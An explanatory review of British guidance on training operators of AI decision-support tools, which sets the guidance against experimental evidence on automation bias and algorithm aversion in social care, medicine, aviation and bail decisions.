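# Training the Staff Who Use AI Decision-Support Tools: Cognitive Biases, Overconfidence and Human-Like Descriptions

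## What the guidance says and whom it is for

A decision-support tool is software that gives a person a score, ranking, classification or written recommendation about a case, which that person then decides. Hospitals, councils, courts, banks and recruiters use such tools. The person who decides the case is the operator, and the patient, defendant or family concerned is the decision subject. Since 2019 two British bodies have published advice on what operators should learn before they start: the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection.

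*Explaining decisions made with AI* (Leslie and Briggs, 2021), a workbook for organisations that want to try the advice out, describes a fictional case from children's social care. A neighbour rings the council, worried about the Smiths' child. A care worker visits, interviews the family and the neighbour, and looks at the output of a statistical model, which gives a 90.36% probability that the child is "at risk". Anything above 50% is flagged. The parents are 41 and 28, one works part-time and the other is unemployed, and they live on £11,953 a year and public benefits. The files show two earlier referrals, some contact with children's services five years ago, and a criminal record for one parent. The parents claim that the referrals came from an angry neighbour with whom they had a dispute, and that the earlier contact was unnecessary. They also point out that the criminal record dates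 from a political demonstration two decades ago. The care worker has to decide whether the child should stay at home.

### Where the 90% comes from

The model in this case is a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds. Its developers start with past cases that record both the family's details and the outcome. "Learning" here means only that a fitting procedure gives each detail a weight, choosing the weights that make the recorded outcomes most probable. The developers keep some cases back (a third of them, in the workbook) and test the weights on those.

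For a new family, the software multiplies each detail by its weight and adds the results. With the weights that Leslie and Briggs give, the Smiths' sum is as follows.

| Detail | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Starting constant | +0.409 |
| Income (−0.0002 × 11,953) | −2.391 |
| Parents' ages | −0.565 |
| One dependent child | +0.024 |
| Two earlier referrals (1.0389 × 2) | +2.078 |
| Earlier contact with children's services | +1.330 |
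| Criminal record of a parent | +0.411 |
| One parent part-time, one unemployed | +0.584 |
| Public benefits | +0.358 |
| **Total** | **+2.238** |

The total is the logarithm of the odds. The formula 1 / (1 + e^−2.238) converts it to a probability of 0.9036, which is odds of a little over nine to one.

A care worker who can follow this sum can work out how much the flag depends on the entries that the parents dispute or explain. Without the two referrals, the probability drops to 54%, which is still high enough for a flag. It drops to 24% without the earlier contact as well, and to 17% if the criminal record is also removed. The flag therefore depends almost entirely on those entries. The arithmetic cannot show whether the parents are telling the truth, and the fitting procedure did not distinguish malicious referrals from well-founded ones.

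Income is easier to misread. Leslie and Briggs's chart of the eight most important features for the Smiths omits income because it ranks features by the size of their weights, and the weight for a single pound is tiny. But with the same weights, an otherwise identical family with an income of £30,000 a year would score about 20%.

The score also depends on two human choices. The first is which outcome the model predicts. In this model, "at risk" means that the council took the child into care within six months of a referral, so the score estimates what the council has tended to do with families who have similar files. This is related to whether a child will come to harm, but it is not the same. The second choice is the threshold above which the software raises a flag. The workbook gives the model a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.84. This means that 14 of every 100 children it flags are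 false alarms, and it misses 16 of every 100 who did go into care. A higher threshold would normally mean fewer false alarms but more missed children, and statistics alone cannot determine which is worse.

Some tools now give the operator a paragraph of text instead. A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, writes the paragraph piece by piece, picking each piece at random according to probabilities that its developers fitted to a very large body of writing. For the Smiths, the paragraph might include a sentence such as "Repeated referrals and earlier involvement point to an elevated risk." The model doesn't produce that sentence from a short table of weights, and it usually applies no threshold. An operator can delete the referrals from the file and ask again, but the same request can produce different text each time, so a changed answer may be partly due to chance. A figure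 such as "90% likely" is also generated text, and may not match how often such cases turn out that way. The reasons given in the paragraph may also differ from the features of the file that shaped the recommendation. Error rates are harder to obtain too, because someone must first decide what counts as an error in a paragraph.

### From a 2019 guide to a page under review

The British advice on training goes back to Leslie (2019), in *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, an Alan Turing Institute guide for the public sector. In about two pages, Leslie advised departments to prepare staff for two opposite errors. One is giving a tool's output more weight than the evidence warrants, now usually called automation bias. The other is giving it too little weight, which Leslie called automation-distrust bias. Leslie recommended teaching staff basic statistics without portraying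 the system as human-like, providing an interface that keeps the user's judgement active, and examining the typical misjudgements in each use case.

Leslie was already working with the ICO on a joint project about explaining AI-assisted decisions. A consultation draft followed in December 2019 and the final guidance in May 2020. Its page on training, the ICO's *Task 5*, repeats much of Leslie's passage almost word for word. The ICO and the Turing added that staff may go along with a result because they fear that disagreeing could make them liable. They also left Leslie's point about interface design out of this page, which therefore relies on training and clear lines of accountability.

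Both documents use "implementer" for the operator. The ICO's *Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI* defines the implementer as someone who relies on the model to supplement or complete a task in everyday work, and who weighs its output together with other evidence. Leslie's "system operator" is instead the technician who keeps the software running. The other roles on the ICO's list are the product manager, the development team, compliance staff and senior management. An organisation that buys its tool from a vendor should make sure the vendor provides enough training and support for the implementers to understand the model.

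The ICO's *Explaining decisions made with AI* has one part for compliance teams, one for technical teams and one for senior managers, and Task 5 is in the technical part. No part is addressed to the operators themselves, so a care worker would normally encounter the advice only through a course that someone else has built from it.

The guidance is not law, and the ICO's *Part 3* describes it as good practice and expressly not a statutory code. In July 2026 the training page was still available, and its wording was the same as in the ICO's *Task 5* of April 2024, except for a notice about the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The guidance as a whole has been labelled "under review" since that Act, but in July 2026 it was not on the ICO's *Technology* list of guidance in preparation. The list did include new guidance on automated decisions. The ICO had published a draft of this that spring, ahead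 of a statutory code expected in 2027 (Arnold & Porter, *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice*, 2026).

### What operators should learn

The ICO and the Turing begin with statistics. Operators should understand that a model's results are generalisations from a population and are always uncertain, and they should know how to read common signs of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval (a range of values compatible with the data). They should know that improving one measure of performance can worsen another, as when moving the threshold raises precision but lowers recall. They should also be able to follow the correlations between a person's details and the output, and judge which are meaningful in that person's case.

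*AI Fairness in Practice* (2024), a later Turing workbook, shows why that last skill is harder than it sounds. It describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma than for other patients. The correlation was real, but it arose because hospitals routinely sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which halved their risk of dying. A user could easily conclude that asthma protects people, and a doctor who sent an asthmatic patient home for that reason would deprive them of the intensive care that had lowered the risk.

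Leslie also advises that operators who see a score from 1 to 10 should see the underlying probability as well. Suppose a score of 9 covers probabilities from 40% to 70%, while scores of 1 to 4 all cover probabilities below 10%. Two families who both score 9 could then differ by 30 percentage points, while a family who scores 1 and a family who scores 4 would differ by less than 10.

Training should cover the tools' strengths as well as their limits. The ICO and the Turing want it to demonstrate useful patterns that people would have missed because they had too little time or too much data, and well-designed models that made human decisions more objective. They also describe two biases, automation bias and automation distrust. Automation bias can produce a commission error, in which the operator acts on wrong advice, or an omission error, in which the operator misses a problem because the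 tool did not flag it. For a family like the Smiths, the commission error would be removing a child needlessly, and the omission error would be closing the file on a child in danger. Automation distrust would mean ignoring a correct flag. A course that only warned about the software could plausibly reduce the first two errors but increase the third.

*Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework for AI* (2022) repeats the advice to teach users about these two biases and credits the ICO and the Turing for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and lists accurate expectations of a system's performance as one possible remedy.

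Operators should also treat the output as support for their own judgement, and apply it to the individual rather than uniformly to everyone with the same score. How much work this takes depends on the field. Leslie contrasts software that looks for early cancers in scans with child-protection scores. The scan software uses mostly image data with little social content, whereas a social worker using a score must find out what an entry like "criminal record" means for a particular family. The demonstration in the Smiths' file is one such fact. The ICO and the Turing ask operators to adjust for circumstances, but also warn them against putting too much faith in common sense and human expertise. They offer no test for telling a sound adjustment from an unsound one.

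The ICO says that training should avoid human-like descriptions of AI, but its page gives no example or reason. Leslie comes closer to a reason elsewhere in the 2019 guide, remarking that AI systems are neither intentional nor accountable, so responsibility has to stay with people. Describing AI in human terms is evidently a hard habit to break, since Leslie and Briggs themselves write that the model "has determined" that the Smith child is at risk.

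### Three misjudgements, and very little about them

Besides the two biases, the ICO and the Turing want courses to include examples of how people go wrong when they weigh statistical evidence. They name three:

- overconfidence in a prediction because the data have been consistent in the past;
- the belief that any cluster of data points must mean something;
- neglect of social patterns that lie beyond the statistical result.

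A care worker might show overconfidence by trusting the 90% because the last thirty flags all looked right. A worker who notices four referrals from one street in a month and concludes that something is wrong there may be reading meaning into chance. A worker would neglect social patterns by taking the Smiths' referrals and benefit claims at face value, without asking whether poor families come to the attention of neighbours and officials more often than rich families who treat their children the same way.

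These readings are partly guesswork, because the list in Task 5 is hardly longer than the one above. "Historical consistency" could refer to a tool that has seldom been wrong or to input data that all point the same way, and the two call for different remedies. The ICO and the Turing recommend teaching by example but give no example of any of the three errors. They also cite no study showing that operators make these errors, and they do not suggest how a trainer could check whether a course had made them less common.

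The list is taken almost word for word from the 2019 guide, where Leslie also cites nothing for it. The guide's reading list includes a 1980 paper by Maya Bar-Hillel on the neglect of base rates (how common an outcome is in the whole group), a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey on training and automation bias, and a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey on people who abandon an algorithm after seeing it err. Leslie does not connect any of them to a particular misjudgement.

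## How people come to follow wrong advice from a tool

Automation bias has been studied in experiments for much longer than the three misjudgements on the ICO's list. This research began in aviation in the 1990s, when the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier asked whether computers that monitor an aircraft's systems reduce human error or only change its form. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students steer a simple simulated flight while watching gauges. Half of them also had a computerised aid that reported events on the gauges and recommended responses. The aid usually agreed with the gauges, which were always accurate.

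When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded 59% of the time, while students who had only the gauges responded 97% of the time. The aid caused the additional misses, which are called omission errors. Students also made commission errors by following the aid about two-thirds of the time when it recommended an action that the gauges contradicted.

Professional pilots also followed wrong advice. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested airline pilots in a more realistic simulator, where the alerting system falsely reported an engine fire while the other engine instruments showed normal readings. Every pilot who received the false alarm shut the engine down, and many later remembered a confirming sign that had never appeared.

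### Attention, shortcuts and shared responsibility

Suppose the care worker in the Smith case opens the file and sees "90%, at risk" at the top of the screen. The score usually affects the care worker's attention first. It is easy to read and the visit notes are long, so the care worker skims the notes or reads them looking for whatever explains the score. The care worker then uses the score as a shortcut, replacing the hard question of whether the child is safe at home with the already answered question of what score the model gave.

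Next, people discount contrary evidence. The parents' story about a feud with the neighbour now looks like an excuse, although the care worker might have taken it seriously before seeing the score. The pilots who remembered a sign that was not there went further, because they falsely remembered evidence that supported the alarm. Finally, people feel that they share responsibility for the decision. The council bought the tool and a manager approved it, so the care worker would not feel solely responsible for wrongly removing the child.

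Real cases need not follow this order, and an operator can go wrong at any of these points. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a review of the experiments, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) name three causes that fit the sequence fairly well. People prefer the route that takes the least mental effort, credit automated aids with better analysis than their own, and put in less effort when they share a task with an aid, much as members of a group do. The evidence for the last cause is more indirect. In simulator studies, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that people who had to answer for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of these errors, but that two-person crews did no better than individuals.

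Parasuraman and Manzey also distinguish automation bias from complacency. Complacency means monitoring an automated system too little, typically because other work competes for the operator's attention. Automation bias means giving the tool's output too much weight in a decision. The two overlap, because an operator who never looks at the raw evidence has nothing to weigh against the output. But an operator can open every document in the file and still show automation bias, by explaining away contrary evidence or looking at it without taking it in. Requiring staff to open the case notes before they decide would address complacency, but might not help a care worker whose reading of the notes is influenced by the score. In the review, both problems appear in experts as well as novices.

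### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), the best-known experiment on AI advice, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. The radiologists assigned each one a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed that a new AI product was suggesting a category, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust the product, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

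| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Fall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

Experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' accuracy when the tool's suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists gave the right category more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still gave the wrong one more than half the time.

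These falls overstate the harm of wrong advice because they compare readings made with wrong suggestions to readings made with right ones, so part of each fall is the benefit of good advice. A comparison with unaided reading would separate the two effects. Sánchez adds that the error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use and that no patient depended on the readings. The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens in a screening clinic.

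Sánchez describes a smaller study that found omission errors. Ten breast-screening readers from the National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the software failed to mark, median sensitivity (the share of cancers a reader found) was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The test set contained far more software errors than a clinic would see, but the result still matters for training because a missing flag gives the operator nothing to question. For example, a care worker can ask why the Smiths scored 90%, but may never open the file of a family that scored 12%.

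In another experiment in the same review, physicians received identical wrong advice labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy to a similar extent under both labels. Some of what is called automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice when the case is uncertain.

### What effort and time pressure change

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the preference for mental shortcuts a strong predictor of automation bias, and illustrates this with an experiment on 2,784 people. For *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited participants online to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Half of the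 participants only had to tick "incorrect" to reject a figure, while the other half also had to find and enter the right one.

The extra work made people reject fewer figures, so they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures. These effects roughly cancelled out. Raw accuracy was slightly higher with the extra work (68% against 66%), but the difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues controlled for the participants' characteristics. Many organisations ask staff to justify in writing any departure from a tool's recommendation. If operators behave like these participants, that rule will reduce both justified and unjustified overrides.

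Attitudes mattered more. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey on AI and automation, and those who viewed them favourably missed more errors and were less accurate overall. Scepticism helped in this study because four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong. With a tool that is right 98% of the time, the sceptics' habit of rejecting correct figures could do more harm than good. Two other changes had no clear effect: offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants, and making the first three figures all right or all wrong.

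The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it cannot separate the errors people missed because of the AI label from those they would have missed anyway. Lack of knowledge seems to have caused many of the misses. Participants caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of numbers from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules.

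In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied time pressure. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. The experts judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, the same 20 with an AI estimate. Half of the images in each round had a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working model, very accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the others.

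The study measures anchoring, the pull that a number exerts on a later estimate. The standard measure is the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 20%, the tool estimates 40% and the pathologist settles on 30%, the weight is 10/20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect, and 1 means the pathologist adopted it completely. The study used a variant of this measure that always lies between 0 and 1. The average was 0.48 without the countdown, 0.54 with it and 0.51 overall.

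Giving the AI's estimate about half the weight can be reasonable. Averaging two independent estimates of similar quality is good practice, and with AI support the experts' average distance from the truth shrank from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But the experts could not entirely ignore the AI's estimate when it was poor, although they gave it less weight. Suppose the true share in the example is 22%. The pathologist's error then grows from 2 points to 8, and the estimate rises above 25%, the minimum that a common method of DNA sequencing needs. The laboratory may then test a sample with too little tumour in it and wrongly report that a mutation is absent.

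Rosbach and colleagues used that 25% threshold to count reversals. In 38 of 560 assisted judgements (7%), an expert switched from the right side of the threshold to the wrong side, matching the AI. In 29, the AI moved an expert from the wrong side to the right one. The tool therefore caused slightly more wrong classifications than it corrected, even though it improved the average estimate. Some of these reversals may be noise, because people who estimate the same image twice will sometimes cross a threshold without any advice, and the study had no second unaided round to measure how often this happens.

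There were 19 harmful reversals both with and without the countdown. The average error in those cases rose from 19 to 28 points with the countdown, though 19 cases are too few to support a firm conclusion. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, as in the mammography study. Experts who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so an operator's confidence is a poor sign that they have checked the AI's advice.

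### Frequent adoption and rare harm

But some evidence suggests that experts doing their own work are less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) sorted experiments by whether they had found this bias. Five that had found it gave paid online workers tasks they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as predicting whether an offender would commit another crime. Three that gave experts a task from their own work found much weaker effects, and four more of that kind found none. The survey's explanation, that online workers have little reason to check the advice, is plausible. However, the bonus in *Bias in the Loop* did not help, and the radiologists in the mammography experiment followed wrong advice even though they were specialists reading mammograms. The experiments in the survey also differed in many ways besides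 their participants.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. Cadets switched from their first answer to a wrong AI suggestion at a rate of 3.9%, compared with 9.0% for the public. Both groups rejected correct suggestions more often than they accepted wrong ones.

The most reassuring figure is from a study at a hospital in Guangzhou, in which pathologists who had been right alone adopted a wrong diagnosis from an AI model in only 12 of 5,264 assisted readings (0.2%). *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested PulmoFoundation, which reads digitised slides of lung tissue. Eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 cases with and without the model, at least four weeks apart. Their accuracy was 83.2% without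 it and 91.7% with it.

The same trial contains a figure that looks much worse. The model's diagnosis was wrong in 120 readings, and in 93 of them (77.5%) the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong one. That is close to the behaviour of the least experienced radiologists in the mammography study. The two findings are compatible because the number of wrong decisions depends on two rates:

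decisions that match the tool's errors = how often the tool is wrong × how often the operator adopts its errors

| Situation | Tool wrong | Error adopted | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PulmoFoundation trial | 2.3% | 77.5% | 1.8% |
| Mammography, inexperienced | 30% | up to 80.2% | up to 24% |
| Mammography, very experienced | 30% | up to 54.5% | up to 16% |
| Inexperienced radiologists, if the tool were wrong as rarely as PulmoFoundation | 2.3% | up to 80.2% | up to 1.8% |

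The mammography figures are upper limits because a radiologist could also choose a wrong category that the software had not suggested. The last row is hypothetical. If the tools were equally accurate, the same habits would produce about the same share of wrong decisions in both studies. Guo and colleagues similarly conclude that harm stayed low in their trial because the model was accurate, and that the high rate of adoption is still a problem to solve.

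The figure falls from 1.8% to 0.2% because the pathologist had already been wrong without the model in 81 of the 93 matching readings, and the strict definition of harm excludes those. The model tended to fail on cases that people also found hard. Even so, when the model was wrong, pathologists gave up at least three in ten of the correct answers they had reached without it. Of the 120 readings with a wrong AI diagnosis, at most 39 could have been right without the model: the 12 that changed from right to wrong, the 26 that ended up correct, and one other.

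The 0.2% may not hold for an organisation's own tool, because both rates can change. A tool that is less accurate on local cases will probably also get some easy ones wrong that operators would have got right alone, so harm could rise faster than the error rate. Sánchez describes a commercial model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had tested it independently. When researchers did, they found that it missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians who saw the alerts one patient at a time could not tell how often the model was wrong.

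The trial's results also limit how much caution training should encourage. In 477 readings, a pathologist who had been wrong alone was right with the model. A course that prevented all 12 harmful changes would still leave patients worse off if it made pathologists reject the advice in more than 12 of those 477. Far more caution would be justified with a tool that was wrong in 30% of cases.

### Fluent text and explanations

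In most of these experiments, the tool gave its advice as a category or a number. Many newer tools write a paragraph instead. Sánchez is concerned that fluent, assured wording conveys more confidence than the output deserves, but notes that none of the clinical studies in the review tested this directly.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) tested how well members of the public judge a language model's accuracy. Participants read the model's answers to factual questions, along with its explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to express doubt where the model's internal probabilities were low, participants' estimates became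 more accurate. The models date from 2024 or earlier and the questions were not casework, so the size of the overestimate may differ for current tools, but the effect of length comes from how people read the explanations.

A tool's text can also change what a person thinks without the person accepting a specific recommendation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which people wrote with a chatbot's help, and both their texts and their opinions moved towards the views the chatbot suggested. A care worker who edits an assessment drafted by a tool may be influenced in the same way and still regard the result as an independent judgement.

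Explaining a tool's output may not be enough to help operators catch bad reasoning. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested explanations with 457 hospital clinicians, who judged the causes of acute breathing failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Unaided, they were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a sound model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with an explanation. Predictions from deliberately faulty models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia because the patient was old, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without an explanation and by 9.1 with one, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations were images that highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind the prediction. For the faulty models, they highlighted areas with no bearing on the diagnosis, but most clinicians did not use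 this clue.

The pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* were also given explanations, such as comparison images and markings on the detected cells, but their estimates still moved towards the AI's. One reason may be that an explanation is often calculated separately, after the prediction, and only approximates how the model reached it. Sánchez points out that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. A persuasive explanation may therefore increase the operator's trust without helping them tell correct predictions from wrong ones.

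How hard advice is to check may matter more than whether it comes with an explanation. Sánchez suggests, as a hypothesis, that AI helps in tasks such as colonoscopy because a doctor can check a marked spot by looking at it, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Participants in *Bias in the Loop* caught most misspelt numbers but few errors of principle, which fits this hypothesis. In the paragraph about the Smiths, the care worker can check "two earlier referrals" against the file in a minute. To check that these "point to an elevated risk", they have to find out who made the referrals and why, and then assess the family afresh.

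## Distrust of good advice and mistaken overrides

Operators also make the opposite mistake and reject correct suggestions, as the cadets and the public did in the West Point experiment. This is automation distrust, which psychologists usually call algorithm aversion. It leads to mistaken overrides, where an override is any decision that departs from the tool's recommendation.

### Where distrust comes from

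One cause of distrust is seeing the tool make a mistake. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked students to forecast how well past MBA applicants had done on their course. The students then chose whether their own forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their cash bonus. Before choosing, each student saw how the model's forecasts had turned out, how their own had, both or neither. The model was far from perfect, but its forecasts had a correlation of 0.53 with the real results, compared with 0.16 for the students'.

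People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. Across five studies, 741 people saw both the model's forecasts and the human ones, and 610 of them saw the model do better. Even these 610 generally chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, although in one study the difference could have been due to chance. Seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in the model in all four studies that tested this, whereas seeing a person's errors lowered confidence in the person in only one.

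An operator who decides five cases a day with a tool that is right 95% of the time will probably encounter an error in the first week. But the participants were students and online workers who had to accept or reject the model for a whole set of forecasts. An operator can accept some outputs and reject others, so one error need not make them stop using the tool altogether.

Frequent false alarms have a similar effect. About one in eight alerts from the sepsis model in Sánchez's review was real, so clinicians had good reason to doubt any single alert. That doubt becomes automation distrust when they stop looking at the alerts, and so miss the real ones, or when they treat a better tool the same way.

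Professional identity may matter too. Participants were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger's forecasts than against their own, though this compares two separate experiments. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion may be stronger in people whom the algorithm threatens to replace. They also cite research in which people judged professionals more harshly for consulting an algorithm than for consulting a person. Some operators are sceptical of AI in general, as some participants in *Bias in the Loop* were.

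Later research found that people often start out trusting algorithms. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that lay people gave more weight to the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This preference weakened when the alternative was their own estimate. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which reduced their accuracy. Earlier studies had mixed results, depending partly on the task. People preferred recommendations for books and jokes from friends, and advice about an operation from a doctor, but found an argument about a logic problem more convincing when it came from a computer.

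These findings fit the 2015 experiments, in which participants who had not seen the model's results had more confidence in it than in human forecasts. Distrust can therefore develop after training, once operators start to see errors. Some control over the output seems to help. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by the same team, found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts slightly.

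### Who is right when they disagree

Suppose a tool answers a yes-or-no question correctly 95% of the time, an operator does so 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Only the tool is right in 19% of cases (0.95 × 0.20), and only the operator is right in 4% (0.05 × 0.80). They therefore disagree in 23% of cases, and when they do, the tool is right about 83% of the time (0.19 / 0.23).

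The odds give the same result. The tool's odds of being right are 19 to 1 and the operator's are 4 to 1, so when they disagree the odds favour the tool by 19 to 4. An override is justified only if the operator is more than 95% likely to be right in that kind of case, or has reason to think the tool is less accurate there than usual.

| Situation | Only the tool is right | Only the operator is right | Tool right when they disagree |
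|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 19% | 4% | 83% |
| Both wrong in 3% of cases | 17% | 2% | 89% |
| Operator also makes every error the tool makes | 15% | 0% | 100% |
| Operator knows a relevant fact that the tool lacks | 7% | 27% | 21% |

In the second and third rows, the accuracies are the same but the errors overlap, as they will if some cases are hard for both the operator and the tool. The operator then catches fewer of the tool's errors, so a disagreement is even more likely to be the operator's mistake. An answer they agree on is also less likely to be right. It is right 98.7% of the time when errors are independent, but only 94.1% of the time in the third row.

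The last row covers only cases where the operator has important information that the tool lacks, such as the reason for the criminal record in the Smiths' file. In these cases, the tool's assumed accuracy falls to 70% and the operator's rises to 90%, so the operator is now usually right.

In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students 21 photographs of eardrums, first without help and then with suggestions from a fictitious AI, 18 of which were correct. Participants scored 64% alone and 75% with the suggestions, but would have scored 86% if they had accepted every suggestion.

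In 1,530 answers, the participant was wrong at first and the AI was right. The final answer was still wrong in 746 of these. In another 322 answers, the participant was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the final answer was wrong in 174 of these. Participants therefore gave over four times as many wrong final answers by not taking good advice as by taking bad advice.

The AI was right in 83% of these 1,852 conflicts. If participants' errors had been independent of the AI's, it would have been right in about 78%, but participants also found the three images with wrong suggestions harder, scoring 41% on them unaided. Some of the changes in participants' answers were probably noise, because even when the participant and the AI had both been right, the participant's final answer was wrong 9% of the time.

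### Judges who override a risk tool

Bail judges in many American courts see a score for the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 62 judges and 37,855 cases in one large city. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

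A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one even if both assess risk equally well, so the researchers compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have followed if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done, but because the court assigned judges to cases almost at random, the researchers could estimate this from the results of judges who released nearly everyone with similar scores.

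The judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. About 90% did worse than the tool, and the other 10% beat it. Angelova and colleagues report the same split in the journal version of the paper.

The better judges were no more experienced than the weaker ones and overrode the tool about as often, but they made better use of information that it lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

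These results may not carry over to social work. The judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing of under five minutes, so they had little chance to learn anything new. A care worker who has visited the family has much more information that the model lacks.

Experience alone may not correct bad overrides, because the feedback is one-sided. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that a judge who releases someone can be proved wrong, but nobody finds out whether a detained defendant would have behaved well. This gives judges a reason to be strict whatever the tool recommends.

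A change in Kentucky law shows how much blame may matter. In June 2011, the state began recommending that judges set no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges already received these risk levels, and the method of calculating them did not change. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimates that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the cut-off. Albright attributes this to judges now being able to share the blame if a released defendant offended. This fits the ICO and the Turing's warning about fear of liability.

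In the 2024 version of the paper, Albright found that the recommendation increased lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants at low or moderate risk and by 9.4 points for Black defendants. The two groups had received similar treatment before the change, so judges were overriding the same recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants, even when their scores were identical.

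Most of this gap came from differences between judges. Those who dealt with more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation for defendants of any race, and the gap shrank by about three-quarters once Albright accounted for how each judge responded to the recommendation. Reviewing one judge's overrides could therefore reveal nothing wrong even though the state as a whole treated Black defendants worse. An organisation has to compare overrides across its offices to find this pattern.

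Strict compliance can also cause unequal treatment. Stevenson and Doleac simulated full compliance with a sentencing tool and found that it would have raised the relative incarceration rate of defendants under 23.

### Clinicians with AI and AI alone

Several medical trials have compared clinicians using an AI system with the system alone. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) review two trials of GPT-4. In the first, access to the model did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well alone.

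Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to improve how doctors and AI work together. Seventy doctors diagnosed written cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared its assessment with theirs and set out where they differed. Doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 85%, and those who answered before consulting it scored 82%. Doctors using ordinary resources scored 75%, but this figure comes from the second group's answers before they consulted the AI, so part of that group's gain may be due to reviewing the case a second time.

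The preprint gives the AI's own score as 87% in the results and 90% in the abstract. Neither way of working scored significantly differently from the AI alone, but the AI's score was based on only 30 responses, too few to rule out a modest difference. Everett and colleagues also found that the doctor's assessment often influenced the AI's "independent" one. In a sample of cases, the AI's output included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had answered first, and 3% of the time when the AI had answered first. An operator who wants an independent second opinion should therefore leave their own answer out of the request.

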